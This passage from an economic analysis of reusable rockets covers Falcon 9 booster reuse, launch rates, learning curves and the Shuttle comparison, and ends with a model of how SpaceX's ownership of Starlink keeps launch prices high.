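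ULA had reasons to estimate that the booster made up a lower share of launch cost. Reed, Holguin and colleagues note in *Vulcan Reuse* that preparing and launching the rocket can make up more than a third of the cost, and reuse doesn't remove that work. They calculate that a 30% payload loss requires a 50% cut in hardware costs just to keep the cost per kilogram the same. A provider that flies rarely also spreads the cost of its staff and launch sites over fewer flights, so the booster is a smaller share of the cost of each flight. Both companies could therefore have been right about their own rockets.

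They also differed on what the lost payload is worth. ULA measured cost per kilogram of capacity, which counts every lost kilogram even when nobody would have used it. Reed and colleagues themselves observe that a Starlink launch, then 60 satellites at a time, filled the fairing while leaving enough performance for recovery. Landing the booster therefore reduces the payload of such a flight very little. The middle column of the table in the previous subsection then applies, and the second flight already saves 27%. However, the operator of an expendable rocket could sell its spare capacity to additional customers, but only if they want the same orbit at the same time and there is room for their satellites.

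ULA also objected that reusing boosters means building fewer of them, which raises the cost of each one. George Sowers, a ULA engineer, compared reusable and expendable rockets with an index similar to the formula above, but added a factor for this increase. Even if each booster cost 50% more, though, break-even in the illustration would rise only from 2.25 flights to 3.5.

ULA preferred to recover only the engines, the most valuable part of the booster for their weight. An inflatable heat shield and a parachute would slow the engines down, so the rocket would not have to save propellant for landing. Ragab and colleagues estimated that recovering the engines would save money after a couple of uses, while landing the whole booster at sea would take ten uses and flying it back to the launch site would never save money. ULA's Vulcan rocket nevertheless entered service in 2024 without engine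 recovery.

### Falcon 9's reuse record

SpaceX first landed a Falcon 9 booster on land in December 2015 and at sea in April 2016. It first reused a recovered booster in March 2017. Aviation Week later reported that Falcon boosters were unlikely to fly more than ten times, the number SpaceX had originally hoped for.

As of August 2020, no booster had flown more than six times. Reed and colleagues counted about 60 successful landings but an average of only three flights per booster, so by ULA's figures reuse had not yet paid for itself. By July 2023 one booster had flown 16 times and SpaceX had made 206 landings, according to Slashdot's *SpaceX Makes Record-Breaking 16th Flight With a Falcon 9 Booster*. Another booster reached 30 flights in August 2025, and the record has risen since.

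The record is twice the number of flights Bruno said a booster would need to make reuse worthwhile. It overstates the benefit, because the average also includes boosters that SpaceX lost or deliberately expended. Still, three flights are enough to make reuse worthwhile on Musk's assumptions and ten on ULA's, and SpaceX has shown that its boosters can fly many more times than either.

Flying a booster more than ten times saves little per launch (in the illustration, the cost falls from 0.51 at ten flights to 0.48 at thirty), but it means SpaceX has to build far fewer boosters. SpaceX flew 165 times in 2025. At that rate, it would need 16 or 17 new boosters a year if each lasted ten flights, but only five or six if each lasted thirty.

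Turnaround has improved less than Musk promised when he planned to fly the same booster twice within 24 hours. In July 2020 the record was 51 days, slightly shorter than the Space Shuttle's. Hackaday's *Falcon 9 Beats Shuttle's Reflight Record* (2020) doubted that SpaceX would ever reach its goal and that anyone needed daily flights. SpaceX could launch often without reaching it, because a booster that flies every 51 days makes about seven flights a year, and 23 such boosters would have been enough for all its launches in 2025.

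### Why reuse needs a high launch rate

The formula so far leaves out costs that don't depend on any particular flight. Turyshev gives a version that includes them:

c = (C_r/n + C_e + C_t + C_f/ν) / m

Here c is the provider's cost per kilogram, C_r is the cost of the reusable hardware, C_e is the cost of the expendable hardware and propellant, and C_t is the cost of turnaround and flight operations. C_f is the annual cost of fixed infrastructure, ν is the number of launches a year, and m is the payload actually carried.

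Suppose that launch sites, the factory and permanent staff cost $500 million a year (an invented figure). Each launch has to cover $50 million of that if there are ten a year, but only about $3 million if there are 165. The difference of about $47 million is more than the cost of a Falcon 9 booster, which is about $37 million according to an estimate Forrester cites. The launch rate can therefore matter more than reuse itself, although without reuse SpaceX would have to build a new booster for each of those launches.

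Development is a fixed cost too. The Space Review reported that Musk put the cost of developing reuse at a billion dollars or more. Soon after the first landing, SpaceX estimated that preparing and refuelling a recovered booster would cost $4 million and save about $18 million, according to Quartz's *The Elon Musk special*. At that saving, it takes 56 reflights to recover a billion dollars, which would take more than nine years for a provider that flies six times a year and about four months at SpaceX's 2025 rate.

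Recovering boosters pays only at a high launch rate, but high prices and thin demand kept launch rates low. Marcuzzi and Terzi describe this as a chicken-and-egg problem. For half a century, nobody had enough flights to justify the investment. SpaceX solved the problem by creating its own demand with Starlink. Falcon 9's size also helped, because a larger booster costs more to build, so each recovery saves more.

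### The learning curve

Frequent flights also move a provider along the learning curve, or Wright's law, which the American engineer Theodore Wright found in aircraft production in 1936:

c(N) = c(1) × N^b

For launches, c(1) is the cost of the first flight and c(N) is the cost of the Nth. NASA's figure is a 15% drop in cost each time N doubles, known as an 85% slope, which gives b = log₂(0.85), or about −0.234.

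Rao (2026), in *Prices and Competition in Vertically Integrated Launch Markets*, applies this slope to Falcon 9 and calculates that the real cost of a launch fell by about 70% between 2012 and 2026. Falcon 9 had flown four times by the end of 2012 and roughly 700 times by late 2026, a 175-fold increase, or about seven and a half doublings. If the cost falls 15% with each doubling, it ends at about 30% of its 2012 level, consistent with Rao's result.

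This prediction depends heavily on the slope. The same number of flights would cut the cost by 54% with a slope of 90%, and by 81% with a slope of 80%. NASA's figure is a default for aerospace work in general, and SpaceX has not published the cost data needed to calculate Falcon 9's own slope.

The few cost figures SpaceX executives have given fit the curve reasonably well. Rao starts the curve at the advertised 2012 price of $54 million and assumes that the margin stays constant. Falcon 9 had flown about 85 times by the spring of 2020, which puts the curve at about $26 million in 2012 dollars. That year Christopher Couluris, a SpaceX director, said that a launch with a reused booster cost $28 million "with everything", and Musk gave a best-case marginal cost of $15 million. The agreement with Couluris's figure may be partly luck, since the curve starts from a price and his figure is a cost.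 The prices customers paid have fallen much less.

The predicted 70% saving includes the third that comes from reuse, because Wright's law describes the total fall in cost from every improvement that comes with experience, such as learning to recover and refly boosters. Reuse also changes what a provider gets practice in. SpaceX now builds few boosters for each hundred flights, so it learns less about building them. But it still has to build a new upper stage for every launch, and it gets practice in landing, inspection and repair that it wouldn't get from expendable rockets.

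### The Space Shuttle as a test

NASA's partly reusable Space Shuttle first flew more than three decades before Falcon 9's first landing, but it never became cheap. It flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011. Its orbiter landed on a runway, and ships towed its two solid-fuel boosters back from the sea. Only the large external propellant tank was new for each flight.

Ragab and colleagues estimate that the whole Space Shuttle programme cost $209 billion, or more than $1.5 billion per mission, and that one additional flight in 2011 cost about $450 million. At that rate, all 135 flights would come to $61 billion. The other $148 billion, 71% of the total, went on development and other costs that hardly depended on how often the Shuttle flew, and it averaged only four or five flights a year.

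NASA had expected to fly the Shuttle weekly. If it had flown 50 times a year for 30 years, the same $148 billion would have added only about $100 million to the $450 million cost of each flight, for an average of about $550 million. The Shuttle could lift at most about 27 tonnes, so this would still have been around $20,000 per kilogram, above the $15,000 that Marcuzzi and Terzi give as the average for the early 2000s. Weekly flights would have made the Shuttle cheap only if they had also reduced the $450 million.

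Refurbishment kept that figure high. Technicians had to inspect the orbiter's heat-resistant tiles one by one, and remove the main engines after flights to inspect and overhaul them. They also had to clean salt water out of the solid boosters, take them apart and rebuild them. NASA spread the cost of the hardware over many flights, but the R in the formula was very large.

The Shuttle also recovered the part of the rocket that is hardest to bring back. The orbiter weighed about 80 tonnes empty and went all the way to orbit, so its wings, tiles and landing gear took up mass that could have been payload. Falcon 9's booster turns back at a fraction of orbital speed, so it endures far less heat and stress.

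Later attempts did not settle whether a better design could make reuse economical. NASA's X-33, a test vehicle for a rocket that would reach orbit in a single stage and return whole, cost $1.33 billion before NASA cancelled it, after its hydrogen tank failed in ground testing. Months before the first Falcon 9 landing, Ragab and colleagues noted that nearly every earlier study had found reuse uneconomic.

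The Shuttle is also an awkward case for Wright's law. At an 85% slope, the law predicts a 68% fall in cost between the Shuttle's first flight and its 135th, almost as much as for Falcon 9. But it predicts only how far cost falls from its starting level, and the Shuttle's cost started high. Counting flights also ignores the long gaps between them. In the model by Su and colleagues, know-how halves in a year without launches, so the amount a provider retains depends mainly on how often it flies. Falcon 9 flew 165 times in 2025, about 37 times the Shuttle's yearly average. At an 85% slope, a steady difference of that size would by itself make unit cost 57% lower.

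## How SpaceX went from entrant to four-fifths of the mass launched

SpaceX launched six rockets in 2014 and carried less than a tenth of the mass that reached orbit worldwide, according to Marcuzzi and Terzi's figures. It has carried more than 80% of that mass every year since 2023, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the June update of its share-sale prospectus. Its share of launches grew more slowly, and fell in 2018 and 2019.

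| Year | Starlink launches | Other SpaceX launches | SpaceX's share of world launches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 0 | 6 | 7% |
| 2016 | 0 | 8 | 9% |
| 2017 | 0 | 18 | 20% |
| 2018 | 0 | 21 | 18% |
| 2019 | 2 | 11 | 13% |
| 2020 | 14 | 11 | 22% |
| 2021 | 17 | 14 | 21% |
| 2022 | 34 | 27 | 33% |
| 2023 | 63 | 33 | 43% |
| 2024 | 89 | 45 | 51% |
| 2025 | 122 | 43 | 51% |

SpaceX grew from six launches a year to about twenty before it started launching Starlink satellites in bulk in 2019, so Starlink cannot explain that growth. Government contracts and a cheap expendable rocket explain more of it.

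### NASA's cargo contracts

After the Shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, President George W. Bush decided to retire the Shuttle once the International Space Station was complete. NASA needed another way to supply the station, so in 2006 it began the Commercial Orbital Transportation Services (COTS) programme, initially setting aside $500 million.

NASA had usually developed rockets on cost-plus contracts, under which it reimbursed the contractor's costs, added a fee and owned the resulting hardware, so taxpayers covered any overrun. Under COTS, it paid fixed amounts as a company reached agreed milestones. The company had to raise the rest of the money itself, but it kept the rocket and could sell flights to anyone. *An Assessment of Cost Improvements in the NASA COTS/CRS Program*, by the NASA analyst Zapata, puts NASA's payments to SpaceX at $396 million and SpaceX's own spending at $454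 million. NASA's other original partner, Rocketplane Kistler, could not raise its share, and Orbital Sciences replaced it.

The first order for flights brought a larger sum. In December 2008 NASA agreed to pay SpaceX $1.6 billion for 12 cargo missions and Orbital $1.9 billion for eight, according to the agency's Office of Inspector General (NASA OIG, 2013). This was an average of $133 million a mission for SpaceX and $238 million for Orbital, including a capsule as well as a rocket. SpaceX had first reached orbit only three months earlier, with the small Falcon 1, and Falcon 9 had yet to fly. Musk has said that the company was close to running out of money.

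NASA also estimated what Falcon 9 would have cost to develop on traditional terms, using a model based mainly on the weight of each part of the rocket and the cost of past projects. NASA's *Falcon 9 Launch Vehicle NAFCOM Cost Estimates* (2011) first estimated $3,977 million under NASA's usual approach and $1,695 million under a more commercial one. NASA staff then visited SpaceX and found that Falcon 9 drew more on Falcon 1, and used more off-the-shelf hardware, than they had assumed. With corrected inputs, the estimates fell to $1,383 million on a cost-plus contract and $443 million at a fixed price. SpaceX actually spent about $300 million on Falcon 9 and $90 million on Falcon 1, and Zapata quotes NASA as having verified both figures.

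The change of contract accounts for only a factor of three in this comparison, which people often cite as a tenfold saving ($400 million against $4 billion). NASA's corrections to the inputs account for the other factor of almost three. Of the $939 million difference between the two contract types, $483 million is the contractor's fee, programme support and a reserve for overruns, which the fixed-price estimate leaves out. The rest comes from assuming that a fixed-price project has less oversight, steadier requirements and leaner management.

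A threefold saving is still large, and NASA did not analyse the reasons in detail. SpaceX attributed it to having a small workforce and limited facilities, and to making parts itself. It estimated that a dollar's worth of work cost three to five dollars when subcontracted, once the subcontractors' overheads and profits were included. Reuse played no part, because all these figures are for the expendable Falcon 9.

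Zapata also compares what NASA paid per kilogram of cargo delivered. By June 2017 this was about $89,000 with SpaceX and $135,000 with Orbital, including failed flights. He estimates that a Shuttle doing the same job with two flights a year would have cost $272,000 per kilogram. Five Shuttle flights a year with average loads would have lowered that to $96,000, but would have delivered about 69 tonnes annually, when the two companies' original contracts called for 40 tonnes in total. Much of NASA's saving therefore came from buying small amounts of transport without paying for a permanent Shuttle workforce.

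NASA kept buying missions after its suppliers' rockets failed. Orbital's rocket crashed near its launch pad in October 2014, and a SpaceX Falcon 9 carrying cargo broke up in June 2015. By then each company's contract was worth up to $3.1 billion, according to NASA OIG (2016). In December 2015 NASA ordered five more missions from SpaceX at a discount, as Space.com reported in *NASA Negotiated Discounts After SpaceX Launch Failure*. By March 2016 it had paid SpaceX $1.7 billion under the contract, some of it for missions that had not yet flown.

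The orders then grew. NASA OIG's *Audit of Commercial Resupply Services to the International Space Station* values the first round of cargo contracts at $5.9 billion for 31 missions and the second, which three companies share, at up to $14 billion. In 2014, NASA also awarded fixed-price contracts to carry astronauts, worth $4.2 billion to Boeing and $2.6 billion to SpaceX. SpaceX's capsule was certified in 2020. NASA OIG found that Boeing's capsule was still uncertified after SpaceX had completed 12 crewed missions.

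### Entry into military launch

SpaceX had more trouble selling to the Pentagon. In 2013 the Air Force had committed to buying 36 rocket cores from ULA without inviting bids. Musk claimed in Senate testimony in March 2014 that competition would save taxpayers more than $1 billion a year (SpaceRef, 2014). Falcon 9 had flown only eight times by then, but SpaceX had contracts for nearly 50 missions worth about $5 billion. NASA's original cargo order was worth about a third as much.

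SpaceX sued the Air Force the following month. It dropped the case in January 2015, after the Air Force agreed to open more launches to competition, and Falcon 9 was certified for military missions that May. In April 2016 SpaceX, the only bidder, won its first contract under the new arrangement, worth $82.7 million, to launch a navigation satellite.

ULA stayed out of that contest partly because the booster of its cheaper rocket, the Atlas V, uses a Russian engine. Congress restricted purchases of the engine after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. Within about two years, ULA had lost both its exclusive position and unrestricted use of the Atlas V.

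Military satellites have added little to the mass SpaceX has launched, but launching them paid well. American policy kept this work closed to foreign rivals, and some of it came years before Starlink earned any revenue.

### Starlink and the missing demand

By the end of 2018 SpaceX had flown recovered boosters more than fifteen times, but it was running short of payloads. It made 21 launches that year by working through a backlog of orders, then flew only 11 non-Starlink missions in each of the next two years. Operators were ordering far fewer large communications satellites than a few years earlier.

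This is the chicken-and-egg problem that Marcuzzi and Terzi describe. They may overstate it slightly, because customers alone would probably have repaid the investment eventually. At 11 reflights a year, SpaceX would have taken about five years to make the 56 needed to recover a billion dollars. But with so few launches, most of a reusable fleet would have sat idle, and SpaceX would have had little reason to make the boosters last for 30 flights.

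Musk announced a satellite internet network in January 2015, eleven months before the first booster landing. SpaceX launched its first batch of 60 satellites in May 2019, and within a year the network, Starlink, was the largest user of SpaceX's rockets. When a customer's satellite is late, SpaceX launches its own instead, so its pads and crews keep working.

Each extra flight spreads SpaceX's fixed costs further and adds to its experience, which makes the next flight cheaper. Cheaper flights let it build a larger network, which had about 9,600 satellites by March 2026. A larger network can serve more people, and Via Satellite's *SpaceX’s IPO Filing Gives First Look Into Company’s Financials* (2026) reports 2.3 million subscribers in 2023 and 8.9 million in 2025. Subscribers' payments help fund more satellites and a bigger rocket.

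The last step is the hardest to check, but SpaceX's accounts allow a rough test. The table's last two rows show each business's cash earnings (operating profit before depreciation, share awards and write-downs) minus its capital spending.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' payloads, tonnes | 205 | 282 | 312 |
| SpaceX's own payloads, tonnes | 1,005 | 1,418 | 1,901 |
| Starlink operating profit | $0.5bn | $2.0bn | $4.4bn |
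| Starlink cash earnings minus capital spending | −$0.9bn | $0.4bn | $3.0bn |
| Launch and spacecraft cash earnings minus capital spending | −$0.5bn | −$0.9bn | −$3.2bn |

SpaceX at first funded Starlink with cash from its launch business, which has had positive cash earnings since 2018, and with capital from investors, who have supplied more than $9 billion for the two businesses since 2002. In 2024 Starlink began to earn more than it invested. In 2025 the launch business, which was developing Starship, spent $3.2 billion more than it earned, and Starlink's surplus of $3.0 billion almost covered the difference.

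The two businesses together still fell short in all three years, by $1.4 billion, $0.5 billion and $0.2 billion. Starlink therefore needed patient investors as much as the revenue for most of its history. It has also had to lower prices to grow. Monthly revenue per subscriber fell from $99 in 2023 to $66 in early 2026, though total Starlink revenue rose by half in 2025.

Marcuzzi and Terzi add that Starlink takes up orbits and radio frequencies that later networks would need, and SpaceX plans to expand it to 42,000 satellites. This would leave less room for a rival rocket company to create its own demand for launches by building a satellite network.

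### How the accounts treat Starlink launches

SpaceX's launch and spacecraft business made an operating loss of $657 million on revenue of $4.1 billion in 2025, because SpaceX spent $3.0 billion on research for Starship that year. Without that spending, the business would have made an operating profit of about $2.3 billion. Starlink made an operating profit of $4.4 billion on revenue of $11.4 billion.

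Launch revenue is also small because Starlink flights, which are most of SpaceX's launches, earn none. SpaceX counts their cost as part of the satellites' value and charges it to Starlink as depreciation over the satellites' working lives. In the first quarter of 2026, only seven of 40 Falcon flights were for customers, and launch and spacecraft revenue was $619 million.

Starlink therefore gets its launches at cost, while a competing network has to pay a launch company's price. For every $10 million that price exceeds SpaceX's cost per launch, Starlink saves $1.2 billion on a year's launches. Part of Starlink's profit comes from SpaceX's cheap rockets, though the accounts do not show how much.

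Spreading the cost over several years also makes a growing network's finances look stronger, because each year's depreciation reflects earlier, smaller spending. Subtracting capital spending, as in the table, avoids this.

The same figures give a rough idea of what a Starlink launch costs. SpaceX's capital spending on the whole Starlink business in 2025 was $4.2 billion, or about $34 million for each of the 122 launches. That also covered about 26 satellites per flight and ground equipment, so the launch itself must have cost a good deal less. The $34 million is not a strict ceiling, though, because SpaceX may count booster purchases as spending by the launch business.

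### What rivals lost for other reasons

SpaceX's competitors also struggled, often for reasons unrelated to Falcon 9. Of the three companies that dominated commercial launch in 2005, Sea Launch went bankrupt in 2009 and last flew in 2014. Russia's Proton rocket failed at least once a year from 2010 to 2015. In July 2013, one turned over seconds after lift-off and crashed near the pad. Faulty engines then grounded Proton for a year from June 2016. It flew 12 times in 2010 but only three times in 2016. Much of this business was open to any supplier with a reliable rocket, and Falcon 9 was also the cheapest.

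Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 removed another competitor. Western customers stopped buying Soyuz launches, and Russia withdrew its crews from the European spaceport in French Guiana. OneWeb, which was partway through launching its internet satellites on Soyuz rockets, turned to India and to SpaceX, its competitor in satellite internet. The war also cut off the Ukrainian stages and Russian engines that Northrop Grumman, which had bought Orbital, used in its Antares rocket. From January 2024 the company launched its cargo capsules to the space station on Falcon 9. NASA had paid for two cargo suppliers to avoid depending on one, but for a time both used the same rocket.

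Europe could not fill the gap. Ariane 5 flew for the last time in July 2023 and Ariane 6 for the first time a year later, four years behind schedule. In the meantime, European governments had to launch a space telescope and several navigation satellites on Falcon 9. Arianespace had also been slow to see the threat. Its chief executive, Stéphane Israël, warned in 2015 against overstating the importance of reuse, according to Payload, and Ariane 6 is expendable.

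ULA meanwhile needed Vulcan to replace the Atlas V and its Russian engines. It had planned to fly Vulcan in 2019 but had to wait for new engines from Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company. Vulcan first flew in January 2024. On its second flight that October, a strap-on booster lost a nozzle, and the military did not certify the rocket until March 2025.

Lack of money does not explain these delays. Payload notes that the Pentagon divided $2.3 billion of development funding among ULA, Blue Origin and Northrop Grumman in 2018, and that private investment in Blue Origin has exceeded $10 billion. In 2017 Blue Origin's chief executive thought its New Glenn rocket needed little experimentation and was mainly a matter of assembling resources, but it first flew more than seven years later. Payload blames company culture, an explanation that may be right but is hard to test.

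These setbacks helped SpaceX most before 2019, when outside customers were its whole business. They can explain only a little of its share today. SpaceX's own satellites weighed 1,901 tonnes in 2025, about 70% of the mass launched worldwide. It would still have carried that share, instead of 82%, if every customer had gone elsewhere.

That calculation leaves out satellites that had to wait for a rocket. In April 2022, Amazon, which is building a competitor to Starlink, booked up to 83 launches on Vulcan, Ariane 6 and New Glenn, none of which had flown. If those rockets had been ready on time, the world total would be larger and SpaceX's share of it smaller.

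### How much reuse explains by itself

Reuse had little to do with SpaceX's first successes. NEXTOR (2018), an American aviation research consortium, tracks the share of the world's commercial launches that went to American providers, excluding NASA's cargo flights. That share rose from zero in 2011 to 35% in 2014 and 41% in 2016, before SpaceX had reused any booster. It jumped to 66% in 2017, although only five of SpaceX's 18 launches that year used a recovered booster. With only a few dozen commercial launches a year, a handful of contracts can change these percentages considerably.

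Falcon 9 was cheap from the start, though less so than SpaceX now suggests. The first version lifted about 10 tonnes, and SpaceX advertised it at $54 million in 2012, or a little over $5,000 per kilogram. That was about a third of the $15,000 that Marcuzzi and Terzi give as the average cost for the early 2000s. The company's prospectus credits NASA with the finding that the first version, in 2010, cut the cost of launch to about $2,700 per kilogram. But the NASA paper on its list of sources, *The Recent Large Reduction in Space Launch Cost* (Jones, 2018), calculates a price rather than a cost, dividing the $62 million that SpaceX was then advertising by 22.8 tonnes, the capacity of a much later version flying without booster recovery.

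Recovering the booster lowers the cost of launching a kilogram by at most another third, on the assumptions used earlier. That saving would win customers from expensive competitors, but it seems unlikely to raise a company's share of the mass launched worldwide from a tenth to four-fifths by itself. In 2025 SpaceX carried about 39% of the mass launched for other operators, and its own Starlink satellites brought its share of all mass launched to 82%.

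Reuse matters far more for Starlink. SpaceX used recovered boosters on 157 of its 165 Falcon flights in 2025, so it needed only eight new ones. Expendable rockets would have required 165 boosters and almost 1,500 booster engines. High launch rates were possible without reuse, at least for a state that did not need to profit from them. The Soviet Union attempted 108 launches in 1982, all on expendable rockets, although SpaceX claims in its prospectus that nobody else has ever launched more than 100 times in a year.

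Starlink has to cover its own costs. At the $37 million that Forrester cites for a booster, new ones for all 122 Starlink flights in 2025 would have cost about $4.5 billion, turning Starlink's $3.0 billion surplus into a $1.5 billion deficit. The actual added cost would be smaller, because boosters built in such numbers would be cheaper and an expendable Falcon 9 could carry more satellites if they fitted inside the fairing. But even at half the price per booster, the surplus would have shrunk to about $0.7 billion, less than a quarter of what SpaceX spent on Starship research that year.

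## Why launch prices fell less than launch costs

Launches have become much cheaper for SpaceX, but its customers have received little of the saving. When the first Falcon 9 booster landed in December 2015, Fortune (2015) predicted that reuse would cut the average cost of a launch to between $6 million and $8 million. SpaceX was then advertising a Falcon 9 launch at $61.2 million, and it now advertises one at $74 million.

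### The advertised price of a Falcon 9

Rao collected these list prices from SpaceX's price sheets, archived copies of its website and the trade press. Each price is for one launch of a whole rocket.

| Year | Advertised price |
|---|---|
| 2012–2013 | $54m |
| 2014–2016 | $61.2m |
| 2019–2021 | $62m |
| 2022–2023 | $67m |
| 2024 | $69.75m |
| 2025 | $69.85m |
| 2026 | $74m |

SpaceX's launch price has risen by 37% since 2012, slightly less than inflation. Using a NASA price index, Rao finds that the price fell by less than 6% in real terms, to about $51 million in 2012 dollars. He estimates from a learning curve that the cost of a launch fell by about 70% over the same period. If SpaceX had passed that saving on to customers and kept the same percentage margin, it would be charging about $24 million per launch in 2026.

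The 70% may be too high. In *From Sputnik to Starship*, Terzi and Nicoli (2026) study 4,405 launches since 1960 and find that since the Cold War, costs within a family of rockets have fallen by only about 8% each time the total payload it has launched doubles. At that rate, seven and a half doublings would have cut Falcon 9's cost by 46%. Their method may understate learning, because they estimate costs for each version of a rocket and could miss savings SpaceX made while flying the same version. The gap between cost and price is large with either figure. A SpaceX director put the full cost of a launch at $28 million in 2020, when the list price was $62 million.

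Falcon 9 has also grown. The 2012 rocket lifted about 10 tonnes, while the average Starlink flight in 2025 carried more than 15 tonnes and still brought its booster back. In 2012 dollars, the list price per kilogram of capacity has fallen about 40%, from about $5,400 to $3,300. But a customer with one satellite that the old rocket could have carried gains nothing from the extra capacity.

Small satellites can fly for far less than the list price by sharing a rocket. Zou and Burch report that SpaceX charges $350,000 for up to 50 kg on a shared flight, and $7,000 for each additional kilogram. Rocket Lab, whose small rocket lifts at most 300 kg, earned an average of $8.5 million per launch in 2025. Its customers pay more because they can choose the orbit and the date. SpaceX also charges different customers different prices, according to Foust, a journalist at SpaceNews, so the list price is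 only a rough guide to what buyers of whole rockets pay.

### What NASA paid

Launch contracts are confidential, so earlier studies had to rely on advertised prices. In *Counting Stars and Costs* (2024), Kim, an analyst at NASA, set out to measure what the agency actually spends on launches. Kim published the full results in 2025.

Kim's study covers 88 uncrewed missions launched between 1996 and 2024, according to Space Insider's *Study Finds NASA Launch Costs Are Rising, Defying Market Assumptions* (2025). NASA's launch cost per kilogram rose by an average of 2.82% a year after inflation, more than doubling over 28 years. Kim found no significant change in the trend after 2016, when SpaceX entered this part of the market. The part of the cost paid directly to launch companies rose faster, by 4% a year, so NASA's own overheads did not cause the increase.

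These figures don't show that SpaceX charged NASA more than its predecessor did. Cost per kilogram can rise even when launches get cheaper, because NASA often buys a whole rocket for a light spacecraft. The average in Kim's data is $152,000 per kilogram, equivalent to paying $100 million to launch a spacecraft of about 660 kg. Kim's models allow for differences in complexity, destination and risk, but with so few missions since 2016, a moderate change in the trend could easily go undetected.

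List prices are also a poor guide to what NASA pays, because its launches often need extra safety checks and custom work. Kim suggests that launch companies may also be keeping their savings instead of lowering prices, because only four American firms were selling launches in 2024 and NASA cannot easily change its plans when prices rise. A planetary probe, for example, has to leave when the planets line up. Cargo flights to the space station are more routine, and their cost fell by 1.9% a year between 2012 and 2022.

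### Why the average cost per kilogram fell so far

In Terzi and Nicoli's data, launch averaged $87,023 per kilogram in 1960 and about $20,000 by the early 1970s. The average stayed roughly level until the early 1990s, then fell to about $15,000 in the early 2000s and $3,868 in 2025.

For this series, Terzi and Nicoli estimate what it costs to build each type of rocket, excluding development, and divide by the most the rocket could carry to low orbit. Kim instead divides what NASA paid by the mass of the spacecraft it launched. The cost per kilogram can therefore rise for a customer that pays a large margin for a half-empty rocket, even while the industry average falls.

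An average can also fall because a cheaper rocket carries more of the mass. In an invented example, one rocket costs $3,000 per kilogram and all the others cost $15,000. If the cheaper rocket carries 10% of the mass, the average is $13,800. If its share rises to 80%, the average falls by 61% to $5,400, even though no rocket has become cheaper.

Terzi and Nicoli separate changes in cost within rocket families from shifts in traffic between families. In their data, the shifts account for the whole fall in average cost before 1995, while costs within families rose. Since then, both effects have lowered the average, but the shift to cheaper rockets has contributed more.

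That largely explains how the average fell while the list price stayed flat. Falcon 9 was already cheap in 2012, when it carried very little of the mass launched worldwide, and by 2025 SpaceX was carrying about four-fifths of it. Customers who moved to Falcon 9 from a more expensive rocket saved money once, when they switched. About 70% of the mass launched in 2025 was SpaceX's own, so the average could fall a lot without any outside customer paying less.

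The series may also understate how far SpaceX's costs have fallen, because Terzi and Nicoli took their figures for modern rockets from public sources, which often repeat advertised prices. They warn that if one company dominates the market, prices may not fall to their cost forecasts of $1,600 per kilogram by 2030 and $300 by 2040.

### The value of a launch to its owner

SpaceX can sell a Falcon 9 launch or use it for Starlink. If it has no launches to spare, selling one means giving up the profit from a batch of its own satellites, so it should refuse any price that doesn't make up for the lost profit. The same holds for any firm that both uses and sells something scarce, such as computing capacity.

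Rao models this with two launchers and two satellite networks. The leading launcher has a cheaper rocket but can fly only k_S times. Its rival has higher launch costs but no limit on flights. Each satellite needs one launch and costs c to build and run. Satellite service sells for θ − γ(N_S + N_K), where N_S and N_K are the numbers of satellites in the two networks, so each extra satellite lowers the price for both. Governments and other customers buy a − bp launches when the launch price is p.

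He compares a market in which all four firms are independent with one in which the leading launcher owns the first network, as SpaceX owns Starlink. The numbers below follow from his illustrative values: θ = 8, γ = 0.1, c = 0.5, a = 11, b = 1 and k_S = 12, with launch costs of l_S = 1 for the leader and l_B = 2 for the rival.

| | All firms independent | Leader owns a network |
|---|---|---|
| Launch price | 4.39 | 6.06 |
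| Satellites in the first network | 3.9 | 10.6 |
| Satellites in the independent network | 3.9 | 0.56 |
| Launches the leader sells | 12 | 1.4 |
| Launches the rival sells | 2.4 | 4.1 |
| Rival launcher's profit | 5.7 | 16.4 |
| Independent network's profit | 9.1 | 0.2 |
| Price of satellite service | 7.2 | 6.9 |

When the leader owns a network, it divides its 12 launches so that the last one is worth the same in either use:

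θ − γ(2N_S + N_K) − c = p − m_S/(2b)

The left side is what the leader would gain from one more satellite of its own, which is 5.33 with networks of 10.6 and 0.56. The right side is what it would gain from one more outside sale, where m_S is the number of launches it sells. That sale brings in 6.06 but slightly lowers the price of the leader's other sales, which costs it 0.72 and leaves the same 5.33.

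The leader will therefore reject any price below 5.33 for a launch that costs it 1. Rao calls the 4.33 difference the capacity rent, the extra value a launch has because launches are scarce.

The rival serves whatever demand the leader leaves, and no one else can undercut it there. Its most profitable price is

p = (a + N_K − m_S + b l_B)/(2b)

or (11 + 0.56 − 1.44 + 2)/2 = 6.06. Common ownership raises the price by 38% because the leader keeps most of its launches for itself, which leaves outside customers more dependent on the rival.

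The leader's network grows because it gets launches at cost, while the independent network pays the market price. In Rao's example, the leader's network is 19 times the size of the independent one. Starlink is more than ten times the size of its nearest American competitor. Users of satellite service gain a little, since the two networks together have 43% more satellites and service costs slightly less. The independent network and customers who buy launches for other purposes are worse off.

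SpaceX's accounts suggest that the Starlink profit it forgoes by selling a launch could be large enough to affect its prices. Starlink made an operating profit of $4.4 billion in 2025 with some 9,600 satellites, or about $12 million a year for a batch of 26. Over a working life of about five years, a batch would earn $60 million, more than the difference between the list price and the cost of a launch. The batch SpaceX gives up would probably earn less than the average one, because the network already covers its best markets.

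### Why the leader's own cost drops out of the price

The price formula includes the rival's cost, l_B, but not the leader's, l_S. The leader flies 12 launches however it divides them between Starlink and outside customers, so its total launch cost is 12 × l_S either way. A lower l_S therefore raises the profit from a Starlink flight and from an outside sale by the same amount, which gives the leader no reason to sell more launches.

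If the leader's cost halves from 1 to 0.5, the launch price stays at 6.06 and the leader's profit rises by 6. The capacity rent rises by the full amount of the saving, from 4.33 to 4.83. If the rival's cost halves instead, the price falls, but only to 5.83.

Even when all four firms are independent, the price stays at 4.39 whatever the leader's launches cost, because the leader still sells its 12 launches and the rival still sets the price for the rest. In Rao's model, the limit on capacity is enough to explain why the leader's savings don't lower the price. Owning a network only explains why the price is higher.

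The result also depends on capacity staying fixed. In an appendix, Rao lets the leader pay for more capacity, with each additional launch of capacity costing more than the last. With his illustrative costs, the leader builds capacity for about 19 launches, and the price is 5.47. If its cost per flight then halves, it builds capacity for about 21, and the price falls to 5.33. Customers receive roughly a quarter of the saving in this version. It seems closer to the case of SpaceX, which went from 25 launches in 2020 to 165 in 2025.

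### Why high prices attract rockets but not satellite networks

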